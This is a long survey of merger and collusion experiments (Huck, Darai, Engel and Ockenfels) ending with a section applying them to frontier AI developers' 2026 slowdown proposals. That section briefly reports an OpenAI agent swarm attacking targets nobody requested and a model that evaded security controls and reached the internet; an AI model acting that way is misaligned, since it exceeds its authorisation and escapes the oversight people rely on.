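The prediction for quantity-setters fits real industries badly. Huck, Konrad and Müller's survey *Merger without Cost Advantages* looks for features of competition that could explain why firms merge even when merging saves no costs. Their *Profitable Horizontal Mergers without Cost Advantages* (2004) notes that two-firm mergers occur in all industries, including those where costs are unlikely to fall. It also cites Banerjee and Eckard's finding that competitors of the merging firms suffered significant losses in the great American merger wave of 1897 to 1903, although the standard theory predicts that they should have gained.

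### What merged firms produced in the laboratory

In *The Merger Paradox and why Aspiration Levels Let it Fail*, Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007) studied Cournot markets that began with three or four firms, two of which then merged. The Nash benchmark predicted total output well, but not how the firms divided it. The merged firms produced significantly more than their competitors, so the mergers were not unprofitable.

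Ferrarese (2017), in *Endogenous Mergers and Leadership Acquisition in Cournot Oligopolies*, describes the merged firm in this experiment as behaving much like a Stackelberg leader, a firm that commits to its output first, and the firms outside the merger as choosing the most profitable reply.

This description is hard to reconcile fully with a total close to the Nash benchmark. In the three-firm market above, a leader would produce 30 units and its rival 15. These are the quantities from before the merger, so the price would stay at 15, and the merged firm would earn exactly the 450 that the two firms had earned separately. Total output would be 45, while the Nash benchmark after the merger is 40. The merged firm can also earn 450 without raising the total above 40:

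| After two of three firms merge | Merged firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Merged firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash benchmark | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Unequal outputs, same total | 22.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 450 | 350 |
| Merged firm leads | 30 | 15 | 15 | 450 | 225 |
| Full collusion, equal outputs | 15 | 15 | 30 | 450 | 450 |

The second row illustrates how all of Huck and colleagues' findings can hold at once, but it is not a result of the experiment. The merged firm produces almost 30% more than its rival, yet neither firm would have much incentive to return to equal outputs. Facing a rival that produces 22.5 units, the smaller firm would do best with 18.75, but this would raise its profit only from 350 to about 352. The merged firm could gain a similar amount by cutting its output to 21.25. A modest influence in the merged firm's favour could therefore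 be enough to keep the outputs unequal.

### Aiming for the old profit

Huck and colleagues explain the result with aspiration levels, the profits that people regard as satisfactory. Ferrarese traces this idea to papers Simon published in 1955. In this explanation, participants in a merged firm aim for what the two firms used to earn. Ferrarese adds that they increase output because they fear the merger will be unprofitable.

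In the three-firm market, the merged firm's profit target would be 450. It would easily meet that target at first by cutting its output, but its profit would fall to 422 once its rival expanded. A participant who always chose the best one-round reply would then cut output further and end up with 400. A participant aiming for 450 would regard 422 as a failure and would probably try a larger output instead.

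The rival's aspiration also matters. It earned 225 before the merger, so a profit of 350 looks good to it, even though the Nash prediction is 400. It can give way to the merged firm and still earn far more than before. In the Nash benchmark, the rival gains a lot from the merger, while the merged firm earns less than it aspired to.

Huck and colleagues base this explanation on control treatments and report that it also applies when a new firm enters a market. Suppose two firms have each been producing 20 units and earning 400. If a third enters, the Nash benchmark falls to 15 units and a profit of 225 per firm. The established firms have a past profit to defend and the newcomer does not, so aspiration levels should lead the established firms to produce more than the newcomer, although all three have the same costs.

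Participants might have produced more in a merged firm because they felt that it represented two firms and deserved the sales of both. Entry is a useful check on this explanation because it involves no merger. If an established firm resists giving up sales to an entrant, that feeling cannot be the reason.

Established firms, however, are less likely to reach their target. If both kept producing 20 units, the entrant would do best with 10, the price would fall to 10, and each established firm would earn 200, less than in the Nash benchmark. Aspiration levels can protect a merged firm's profit because there is only one such firm and its rivals produce less in response, whereas two established firms with the same ambition reduce each other's profits.

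Habit is a simpler explanation. Participants may stay close to the output they are used to, which would also make a merged firm larger than its rivals and an established firm larger than an entrant. But if a merged firm kept producing 30 units and its rival replied as theory predicts, total output would stay at 45. The Nash benchmark predicted total output well, which suggests that merged firms cut back somewhat. Aspiration levels are consistent with such a cut, as long as profit does not fall.

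### Mergers with a leader in the market

*Mergers in Stackelberg markets* (2009), a later experiment, began with one leader and two followers. Merging should pay in such a market even without cost savings. With the same demand as before, the leader produces 30 units and each follower 10, so they earn 300, 100 and 100. Whichever two firms merge, theory predicts a market with one leader and one follower, which produce 30 and 15 units and earn 450 and 225:

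| Merging firms | Joint profit before | Predicted profit after | Outsider's profit before | Outsider's predicted profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and one follower | 400 | 450 | 100 | 225 |
| Two followers | 200 | 225 | 300 | 450 |

Both kinds of merger took place in the experiment, but the predicted gains did not appear. Mergers left the merging firms' profits unchanged and benefited the firms that did not merge.

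Merging participants thus neither suffered the losses nor made the gains that theory predicted. They would behave this way if they aimed for their former profit and stopped adjusting once they reached it. The absence of gains could also have other causes, such as the resistance by followers that Fonseca and colleagues observed.

### Information inside the merged firm

Huck, Konrad and Müller's 2004 model explains profitable mergers without appealing to psychology. Many merged companies keep the old firms as subsidiaries that make their own decisions. The model assumes that one subsidiary sees the other's output before outsiders do. The subsidiary that decides first then has a reason to produce a lot, because it knows that the second will cut its output by half a unit for every extra unit it sees. Outsiders cannot see the first subsidiary's output when they choose theirs, but they can predict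 it.

If two of the four firms in the market above merge, the subsidiary that moves first produces 20 units, and the other subsidiary and the two outsiders produce 10 each. The merged firm earns 300, whereas the two firms earned 288 in total before the merger. Each outsider's profit falls from 144 to 100, and the price falls from 12 to 10, so buyers gain. Headquarters does not have to impose this order of decisions. If the subsidiaries choose their own timing, one moves first and the other waits, as in Hamilton and Slutsky's game.

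Huck, Konrad and Müller admit that information flows inside companies are hard to observe, but cite a few cases in support. When American meat-packers merged in the 1980s, production shifted to the large plants while the small ones stayed open. After Pepsi and Quaker merged in 2001, one closed two of its five plants and the other did not cut back. The model predicts this kind of uneven adjustment between merged firms, although it could have other causes.

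The information model does not fit the 2007 experiment well. It predicts that a merger of two firms out of four raises total output from 48 to 50. The standard theory, which predicted total output well, predicts a fall to 45. In a market that starts with three firms, the information model still predicts that merging lowers the two firms' combined profit, from 450 to 432. Aspiration levels therefore explain the laboratory result better. The information model may still apply to real mergers, where a company's size and internal structure matter more.

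### Unequal behaviour between firms with equal costs

Here a merger created inequality without any difference in cost or capacity. A merged firm and an outsider would face identical choices if they met for the first time, but they behaved differently because one of them had higher past profits to match.

This affects how to read experiments that compare separate groups. Fonseca and Normann gave the merged firm more capacity, but their participants had not been through a merger, so they had no pre-merger profit to defend.

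When competition authorities calculate the Herfindahl index after a merger, they usually assume that the merged firm keeps both partners' shares, which would give it two-thirds of a three-firm market. In theory, its share should fall to a half. Since merged firms produced more than their competitors, the authorities' assumption may be closer to the truth than the theory suggests, though a merged firm may not keep both partners' full shares.

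Huck and colleagues' experiment does not show how mergers affect collusion. Total output was close to the Nash benchmark, so firms did not collude much on average, but this could be because the merger had little effect or because two opposite effects cancelled out. Hanaki and Masiliūnas review several Cournot experiments without mergers. In one by Le Coq and Orzen, four firms produced more than the benchmark and two firms produced less. Van Koten and Ortmann also found high output with four firms, but no significant departure from the benchmark with three or two. A merger that leaves two firms may therefore encourage restraint because there are fewer of them, while the merged firm produces more to try to match its old profit.

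In the example, the merged firm produces 22.5 units, slightly more than its best one-round reply, so its large output is not itself collusion. The rival produces 17.5 units, slightly less than its best reply, but the price is no higher than in the Nash benchmark, so the merged firm gets the whole benefit of the rival's restraint.

Aspiration levels would not necessarily prevent the firms from colluding. If both produced 15 units, the price would be 30 and each would earn 450. That would meet the merged firm's target, but it would be no better off than before, despite merging and holding back output, while its rival's profit would have doubled. The merged firm's managers might well ask for two-thirds of sales, the combined share of the merging firms before the merger. That would leave the rival with 300, less than the 400 it could expect from open competition. Two firms with equal costs could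 then have the same trouble dividing the market as Mason's unequal pairs.

None of the merger experiments in quantity-setting markets tested whether this happens. *Merger policy* (2009), a survey of laboratory work on mergers, reports that very few experiments had explicitly studied merger policy. A direct test would use a random stopping rule and compare markets that a merger reduced to two firms with markets that had two firms from the start.

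## Mergers that the participants choose themselves

Huck and colleagues, like Davis and Holt before them, chose which firms would merge. Real firms make that choice themselves, and they may be most eager to merge where collusion has failed. To test this, Darai and colleagues let participants propose and reject mergers.

### Four owners and four chances to merge

In Zurich in 2014, groups of four played the costless price-setting market described in the first section, in which the lowest price wins all 300 buyers. Each participant owned one firm and set a price from 0 to 100. They played 50 rounds in five phases of ten. Between phases, participants reviewed everyone's recent prices and profits, then had two minutes to make merger offers.

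Merger offers involved no payment. If the other owner accepted, the participant who had made the offer then set both firms' prices, and the two split the combined profit equally until the end of the session. Later mergers worked the same way, so three partners each received a third. Each owner could take part in only one merger per break, so a market could go from four owners to two in the first break but could not have a single owner before round 21.

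A single owner can charge 100, but as long as at least two owners remain, they can undercut each other and the Nash benchmark stays close to zero. A merger that leaves at least two owners therefore has no unilateral effect in this market, so any price rise it causes must come from collusion.

Not every merger should make collusion easier, however. Tied firms split the buyers equally, and a merged company still counts as several firms. If all firms charge 100, an owner with one firm gets a quarter of the buyers and earns 7,500 a round, whoever owns the other three. Undercutting slightly earns almost 30,000 once, and a price war then earns next to nothing. The minimum discount factors are:

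| Firms per owner | Smallest owner's share of buyers | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1-1 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 2-1-1 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 3-1 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 2-2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Collusion is easier than in the original market only in the market with two equal pairs. The owner of three firms could make collusion easier by pricing two of them out of the market, which would give the rival half the buyers, but the owner would give up a quarter of all sales. Because participants knew which round was last, the figures can be used only to rank the markets.

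### What happened to prices

Mergers were common. After the first break, seven of the 23 markets still had four owners, eight had three and eight had two. Six markets had a single owner by the third phase, 16 by the fourth and 19 by the last. (The paper lists 64 participants for this treatment, enough for 16 markets, and does not explain the other seven. One more session of 28 people would account for them.)

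The table shows average prices by number of owners. The last two columns give the difference from markets with four owners, with standard errors in brackets.

| Owners | Average price | Average profit per participant | Price difference, all rounds | Price difference, same round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 1,725 | | |
| 3 | 11 | 825 | −11.5 (5.8) | −31.4 (16.5) |
| 2 | 44 | 3,300 | +21.3 (10.5) | +1.0 (22.9) |
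| 1 | 99 | 7,425 | +76.7 (8.3) | +55.8 (25.6) |

Markets with two owners charged about 21 more than markets with four, but the difference disappears when Darai and colleagues compare prices in the same round. The differences between markets with one or three owners and markets with four also fall by about 20, while the gaps between one, two and three owners hardly change. Controlling for the round must therefore change the four-owner baseline. Every market had four owners in the first ten rounds, and those rounds make up most of the four-owner average. The few markets that still had four owners later charged considerably more than that average, and markets with two owners charged no more than these.

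This is not a fair test of merging either. Four-owner markets that merged in the next break had an average price of 17.5, compared with 36.2 for those that did not. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17), but if it is real, markets stayed unmerged because they were already doing well, and comparing merged markets with them understates what mergers achieve. There were also only seven four-owner markets in the second phase and at most two in the third. The estimated effect of having two owners has a standard error of 22.9, so it could be anything from a fall of 44 to a rise of 46.

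Only monopoly clearly raised prices in this experiment, and a firm with no rivals can raise prices without colluding. Participants used mergers to replace collusion. The evidence that mergers helped the remaining rivals to collude is weak, although Darai and colleagues describe their results as strong evidence of coordinated effects.

### Who received the offers

Darai and colleagues were especially interested in mavericks, because competition authorities often oppose a merger that would remove one. In early 2000 Continental Airlines tried twice to raise US fares by $20 to $40 per round trip. American, Delta, TWA, United and US Airways promptly followed, but Northwest did not, and all of them withdrew the increase. Some days later Northwest raised its fares by a similar amount, the others matched it, and the increase lasted. The Justice Department opposed a planned alliance between Continental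 and Northwest, and the two airlines abandoned it shortly after the trial began.

A maverick can also reverse the usual reasoning about unequal firms. The Justice Department opposed H&R Block's 2011 attempt to buy the tax software business TaxACT because TaxACT was a maverick. The merger might otherwise have looked good for competition, because it would have brought the second-largest firm in the market closer to the largest. In other cases, a maverick can help a merger win approval. *Maverick*, by Engel and Ockenfels, describes an Austrian credit insurance merger that gave the new company about half of the market. The European Commission approved it partly because a recent entrant was pricing aggressively.

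In the experiment, owners made more offers when market prices were low and when the highest posted price was high. The two estimated effects are equal and opposite, at 0.11 offers per unit of price, so the number of offers depended on the gap between the two prices and not on their overall level. Widening the gap by 10 added about one offer per market in each break. The offers seem to have come from owners who wanted a high price and kept losing their buyers to someone cheaper.

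The offers went disproportionately to that cheaper firm. A participant who priced 20 below the market average received about 0.4 more offers per break than one who priced at the average. Darai and colleagues conclude that mavericks are the main targets of mergers. But offers cost nothing, and nearly everyone got one. Their analysis of replies covers 175 of a possible 215 cases.

More offers did not lead to more mergers. Owners who earned more than their rivals were more likely to refuse, though a low price in itself did not predict refusal. Owners also accepted more readily in markets where prices were already high and close together. These patterns offset each other, so the number of completed mergers was unrelated to the market price. Darai and colleagues argue that an authority that treats past collusion as the main warning sign could overlook firms that want to merge because they have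 failed to collude. They did not test whether buying a maverick raises prices more than buying any other firm.

### When the last independent owner should refuse

Suppose three participants have merged and offer to buy out the fourth. The resulting monopoly would earn 30,000 a round, so each of the four partners would receive 7,500. If the fourth can win all 300 buyers at a price p, staying independent earns 300p, which is more than 7,500 if p is above 25. Darai and colleagues therefore point out that a maverick who expects to sustain more than a quarter of the monopoly price does better alone.

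The calculation assumes that the maverick wins every buyer. At the average price of 44 in markets with two owners, total profit was 13,200 a round, so an independent owner needed about 57% of sales to earn more than the 7,500 from joining. With half of the sales, the independent owner would earn 6,600. Joining would then add only 900 for this owner, who has to agree to the merger, but 5,300 for each of the three partners, who would go from 2,200 to 7,500.

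Darai and colleagues checked whether participants reasoned in this way. For each owner who received exactly one offer, they projected the profit from accepting and from refusing, assuming that everyone's prices would stay the same and that a monopoly would charge 100. Owners accepted more often when the projected profit from accepting was higher and less often when that from refusing was higher. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and the model explains about 7% of the variation in replies. Profit comparisons probably played some part, but most of the variation must have other causes, such as how participants felt about giving up control.

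### Merging even when collusion works

If participants merge because they cannot collude, they should lose interest in merging when collusion succeeds. To test this, Darai and colleagues let the owners in seven other markets chat before every round. Chat greatly helped these equal firms collude, as it did the unequal pairs in Harrington and colleagues' markets. The price was 100 in all but 9 of the 240 rounds in which a market had more than one owner.

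Five of the seven groups merged until only one owner was left. The most common reason they gave in the chat was fear that collusion would break down in the final rounds. Four owners who each charge 100 earn 7,500 a round, the same as they earn as partners in a monopoly, so merging protected them from a breakdown without reducing their earnings. In this treatment, the computer set the price to 100 once a market had a single owner.

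Groups needed two breaks to get from four owners to one, so those that wanted this protection in the last ten rounds had to start merging by round 30. Most acted sooner. The two groups that never merged account for 100 of the 240 rounds with several owners, so the other five had several owners for only 28 rounds on average.

The two groups that kept all four owners held the price at the monopoly level throughout, so the breakdown that the others feared was not inevitable. The motive to merge also comes from the design, since a random stopping rule would have left no predictable collapse to guard against. Managers of real companies might fear a collapse for other reasons, such as a change in a rival's leadership. They also have a legal reason to prefer mergers. Darai and colleagues cite Bittlingmayer and Lamoreaux, who argue that the Sherman Act of 1890 pushed American firms towards mergers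 because it outlawed price-fixing agreements but not mergers.

A further treatment banned monopoly, which should have made merging less attractive, but six of seven groups still merged down to two owners. They may have expected two firms to collude more easily, or used the merger button because it was there. Four-owner markets charged 46 on average in this treatment and 23 in the main treatment. This difference was not statistically significant. The markets had the same number of firms and the same pricing rules, yet the difference between them is slightly larger than the price rise with two owners in the main treatment. This is another reason not to read much into that rise.

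### The gain from staying outside

Darai and colleagues chose a price-setting market partly to avoid a problem that arises when firms choose quantities, where outsiders gain from a merger without doing anything. The previous section's market, in which the price is 60 minus total output, shows how this can block a merger that would benefit all three firms:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
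| No merger | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| A and B merge, C stays out | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| All three merge and share equally | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| All three merge, C gets what it would earn outside | 250 | 250 | 400 |

A monopoly earns 900, enough to give every firm 75 more than it had. But if C expects A and B to merge anyway, it will turn down a 300 share because it can earn 400 by staying out. A and B can reason the same way, so each firm would like the merger to happen without it. This is the insiders' dilemma, which economists trace to Stigler (1950) and to later models by Kamien and Zang.

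The last row of the table shows how all three firms can still gain from merging. A and B can merge first, at a small temporary loss, and then pay C the 400 it would get by staying out. A and B end up with 250 each, which is still more than 225. C, which held out, gains seven times as much as either of them.

Lindqvist and Stennek found support for the dilemma in their laboratory markets, but were surprised that concerns about fairness also prevented mergers. Some mergers that theory predicted did not happen because they required an unequal split of the gains. In the example, an unequal split solves the dilemma, so a dislike of unequal shares would remove the easiest solution. Such a dislike also fits Fischer and Normann's finding that pairs with unequal costs did not divide their profits as bargaining theory suggests.

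The rules of Darai and colleagues' market did not allow unequal splits, which matters most for the last independent owner. Suppose that a maverick wins every buyer at 44 and earns 13,200, while the three partners earn nothing. A monopoly would earn 30,000, so the partners could match the maverick's 13,200 and still have 5,600 each. Under the equal-split rule, they could offer only 7,500. Some of the refusals in the experiment may therefore reflect the terms on offer and not unwillingness to merge. Lindqvist and Stennek's result suggests that some participants would still have rejected the unequal terms if they had been free to bargain.

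Staying out of a merger can also be worse than taking part. Fridolfsson and Stennek (2004), in *Why Mergers Reduce Profits and Raise Share Prices*, analyse the case where a merger hurts the firms it leaves out, and firms merge so that their partner cannot merge with a rival instead. For example, suppose that three firms earn 100 each, and that any merger of two leaves the partners with 90 each and the third firm with 60. If investors are sure that a merger is coming but don't know which firms it will involve, they value each firm at the average of 90, 90 and 60, which is 80. When two firms announce a deal, the value of each rises from 80 to 90, although its profit falls from 100 to 90. Fridolfsson and Stennek offer this as an explanation for the finding that mergers often reduce profits but raise share prices.

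### Buying out an aggressive entrant

Firms can also be reluctant to buy out a maverick because one firm pays for the purchase and all of them benefit. Engel and Ockenfels (2013) studied this reluctance in *Maverick*, using entrants who were aggressive by temperament. Economists usually expect a maverick to have low costs or spare capacity, and so to be large, yet competition authorities often describe mavericks as small. Personality could explain the difference, because a manager who enjoys beating rivals may undercut them whatever the firm's size.

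To find rivalistic people, the experimenters first had participants make 32 choices about how to divide money between themselves and a stranger. Twelve of the 88 participants with known scores were rivalistic, meaning that they gave up some of their own money to come out further ahead of the stranger. A few days later, two participants in each group competed for ten rounds in a Cournot market with a price of 100 minus total output and no costs. A third watched and then, to the surprise of the other two, joined for ten more rounds. The newcomer was strongly or mildly rivalistic in nine groups, selfish in eleven, and inclined to share in eleven.

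On average, the type of entrant made no difference to output, but it did matter when the first two firms had been colluding. If they had held output at the monopoly level, the estimates imply that each firm later produced 3.8 units more with a rivalistic entrant than with a sharing one. A selfish entrant had the same effect, so on this measure ordinary self-interest is enough to disrupt a collusive pair. Engel and Ockenfels then compared the incumbents' output with its earlier trend, adjusted for a third firm. Incumbents who faced a rivalistic entrant produced about 2.4 units less than this trend in all but the last round, while those in the other groups showed no such drop. There were only nine rivalistic entrants, so this result is suggestive at best. Incumbents whose outputs had been similar to each other before entry did not cut output significantly, which suggests that a well-established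 pair is less likely to give way to an entrant.

The model that Engel and Ockenfels use shows why buying out such an entrant does not pay. The entrant cares about its own profit and also, half as strongly, about its lead over each rival. If everyone knows this, the entrant produces 33.3 units and the incumbents 22.2 each. Suppose that an incumbent can pay the entrant its profit of 741 to leave, after which the remaining two earn the Nash profit of 1,111 each:

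| | Incumbent A | Incumbent B | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buyout | 494 | 494 | 741 |
| A pays for the buyout alone | 370 | 1,111 | 741 |
| A and B share the cost | 741 | 741 | 741 |

A would lose 124 by buying out the entrant alone, while B would gain 617 without paying anything. A would still lose if the entrant were more rivalistic. However strong the entrant's wish to win, its profit and A's together never fall below 1,200 in this model, and A would earn only 1,111 after the buyout. A and B would each gain 247 by sharing the cost, but they would have to agree to do so.

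Engel and Ockenfels predicted that no buyouts would take place, and report that their data confirmed this. Darai and colleagues suggest that the incumbents may also have held back because they disliked falling behind, since whoever pays ends up far poorer than the other. In Darai and colleagues' own experiment, participants paid nothing to acquire a firm and always earned the same as their new partner, which may help to explain why they merged so readily.

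## Frontier AI developers as unequal rivals

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, face a problem similar to that of the firms in these experiments. If they all slowed down, each would have more time to make its models safe, but each could also gain by hurrying while the others wait. Restraint here means slower development instead of higher prices, and unlike collusion between sellers, it might benefit the public.

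### How unequal the developers are

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, looked like the leader for much of 2026. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) said that Anthropic was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row, and was outcompeting its rival OpenAI. But *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a repost of hostile commentary, reports Google's claim that its Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding agents. It also relays a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

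In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it would mean for the United States or China to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. The same questions apply to companies, because a firm can be ahead in revenue and behind in coding, and the order can change with the next release. Experimenters usually give one participant a lower cost or a larger capacity for the whole session, so their participants have no such doubt about who is ahead.

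The gap between American and Chinese developers is wider. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It also cites the think tank IFP's estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's broader term for this is "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Followers can also buy datasets more cheaply a few months later and copy proven methods.

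Developers can therefore have very unequal resources and still be fairly close in capability. A leader's progress helps its rivals, which does not happen in most of the laboratory markets.

### What the developers have offered

Anthropic has often made its restraint depend on its rivals. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. According to Fudan University's account of a report on a pause mechanism, a lab that stops alone falls behind without achieving its safety aims, so labs in several countries would have to stop together and verify that they had.

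When the leading labs are only months apart and no general agreement exists, neither condition is likely to hold. Anthropic nevertheless held back its Mythos model for four months, according to a statement by Amodei reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress across the industry. He worried that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

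- Each company gives independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation and warned against concentrating power in a few hands (Kanchwala, *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). Three days after Amodei's essay, ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's decision to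 delay a model over safety concerns.

Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. By then, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

Companies have since acted individually, without a common slowdown. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them evaded security controls and reached the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to at least January, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait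 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The delay is partial, since smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches notes that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the work the company postponed. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have trained them well before September, so the releases do not show that it sped up while Anthropic waited.

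### Dividing a slowdown

In a laboratory market, unequal firms have to decide how much each will cut its output or how they will share the buyers. Developers who slow down have to decide what happens to the leader's advantage. Suppose that one lab is four months ahead of another, that both normally progress at the same speed, and that neither learns from the other:

| Form of slowdown | Leader's advantage afterwards |
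|---|---|
| Only the leader delays, by six weeks | About 2.6 months |
| Both delay by six weeks | 4 months |
| Both work at half speed | 8 months, while the slow pace lasts |
| Neither may pass a fixed capability level for at least four months after the leader reaches it | None |

Delaying all developers equally keeps them in the same order. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares a slowdown to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Halving both developers' speed doubles the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position, even though the rule is the same for both. A capability limit lets the follower catch up unless the leader first meets the conditions for going further.

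The developers' proposals differ in these effects. In the Chinese edition of UA.News, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Amodei would rather bar companies from training or deploying models of a given capability without matching safeguards than limit computing power. OpenAI also proposes levels that a company may enter only after showing that it can handle the risks. Such rules would favour the company that prepared its safeguards first, which may not be the one with the best model.

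In an invented example of what the two sides could accept, two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both hurry, the leader has a 70% chance of winning, but there is a 20% risk of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If both slow down, the risk is 5%. If one hurries alone, its chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points and the risk is 12%.

| | Leader's expected gain | Follower's expected gain |
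|---|---|---|
| Both hurry | 56 | 24 |
| Both slow down and keep their odds | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| Both slow down and have equal odds | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Leader hurries alone | 79.2 | 8.8 |
| Follower hurries alone | 44 | 44 |

The leader would reject equal odds, because it earns 56 without an agreement. Both labs gain only if the agreement leaves the leader with between about 59% and 75% of the chances. They still have to choose a figure within this range, as Mason's unequal pairs did. If the agreement preserves their odds, the follower gains more by cheating (15.5) than the leader does (12.7).

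In this example, the labs gain from slowing down only because the risk of disaster falls. A follower who thought the risk was 1% either way would expect a payoff of 29.7 whether or not the labs hurried, so it would gain nothing from an agreement that kept the odds of winning the same. Labs whose leaders disagree about the danger, as Zuckerberg and Amodei seem to, may therefore be unable to agree on any division.

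### What the laboratory results would predict

Each prediction in this table is an inference, because the participants chose prices, outputs or whether to share ideas, and none of them was developing AI.

| Laboratory result | Inference for the leader | Inference for the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Only the low-cost firm cut output (Mason) | Slows down and loses part of its lead | Continues at its own pace |
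| Slightly unequal costs ended collusion (Argenton and colleagues) | Insists on keeping even a small lead | Insists on equal terms |
| Unequal firms kept prices high when the rules split buyers equally (Argenton and Müller) | Accepts a single rule for everyone | Accepts the same rule |
| The largest firm lost least in a price war (Fonseca and Normann) | Is the first to abandon restraint | Cannot punish the leader effectively |
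| Followers undercut a price leader more when it left them a small share (Dijkstra) | Announces restraint first | Follows only if its prospects are good enough |
| Unequal pairs found stable terms only through free discussion (Harrington and colleagues) | Makes concessions in talks | Gains more than the leader does |
| A large lead discouraged the first act of sharing (Ganglmair and Holcomb) | Hesitates to begin, then continues | Responds in kind |

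The predictions conflict over which firm would break an agreement. In Mason's market the smaller firm failed to hold back, while the theory for markets with limited capacity predicts that the largest firm would break it. The capacity result holds only if there are buyers the small firm cannot serve. An AI leader has such buyers only if customers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere, which is doubtful when rivals are a few months behind.

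Argenton and Müller's result suggests that a common waiting period might be easier to agree on than separate targets for each company. Their rules divided the prize equally, but an equal waiting period leaves the leader ahead, so the follower may not regard it as neutral.

The events of 2026 fit several rows loosely. Anthropic accepted a costly delay while Google kept releasing models, which resembles the restraint of Mason's low-cost firms. OpenAI proposed limits hours after Anthropic did, as a firm following a price leader might. But a company gives up little by proposing limits, and OpenAI's delay in September followed a security failure. Nobody can tell from these few decisions whether the companies were responding to each other or solving their own problems.

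### Why a lead may make restraint easier

A company that is far enough ahead can delay and still finish first. Similarly, the leader in Davis and Holt's market could raise its price alone because its rivals could not serve every buyer. Anthropic's February policy follows this logic. Its delay of Mythos is an example, since Amodei thought the company was several months ahead at the time.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team's safety level, s, is the probability, from 0 to 1, that its AI causes no disaster. Each team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. If no disaster follows, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

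Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most that much. Accepting second place is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake if

s ≤ Δ / e.

The right-hand side is the highest safety level that the leader can keep without provoking the follower, up to a maximum of 1:

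| Leader's advantage, Δ | Moderate enmity, e = 0.5 | Strong enmity, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A longer lead allows more caution, and teams that dislike each other need a longer lead for the same level of safety. The leader may still choose less safety if it expects the follower to abandon safety altogether, because any level above its lead, Δ, would let the follower overtake it.

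When followers learn from a leader's models, the leader also loses less by waiting. ChinaTalk argues that if distillation and similar methods give Chinese labs six months of progress, and American labs withhold new models for an extra six months, the Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap may then hardly change. Tighter limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

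This advantage shrinks if followers can no longer learn from the leader. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that early evidence points to a 90% to 99% fall in the data that distillers harvest. If barriers to distillation work, followers will advance more slowly, but they will also slow down less when the leader does, because more of their progress will be their own.

### Why a lead may make restraint harder

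In the most cautious equilibrium of the same race model, the leader uses its whole advantage for safety, so the two teams are level after subtracting safety. This does no harm if the race ends there. If another generation of models follows, the leader may start it with no advantage, so a company that expects several more rounds has a reason to keep part of its lead and accept more risk now.

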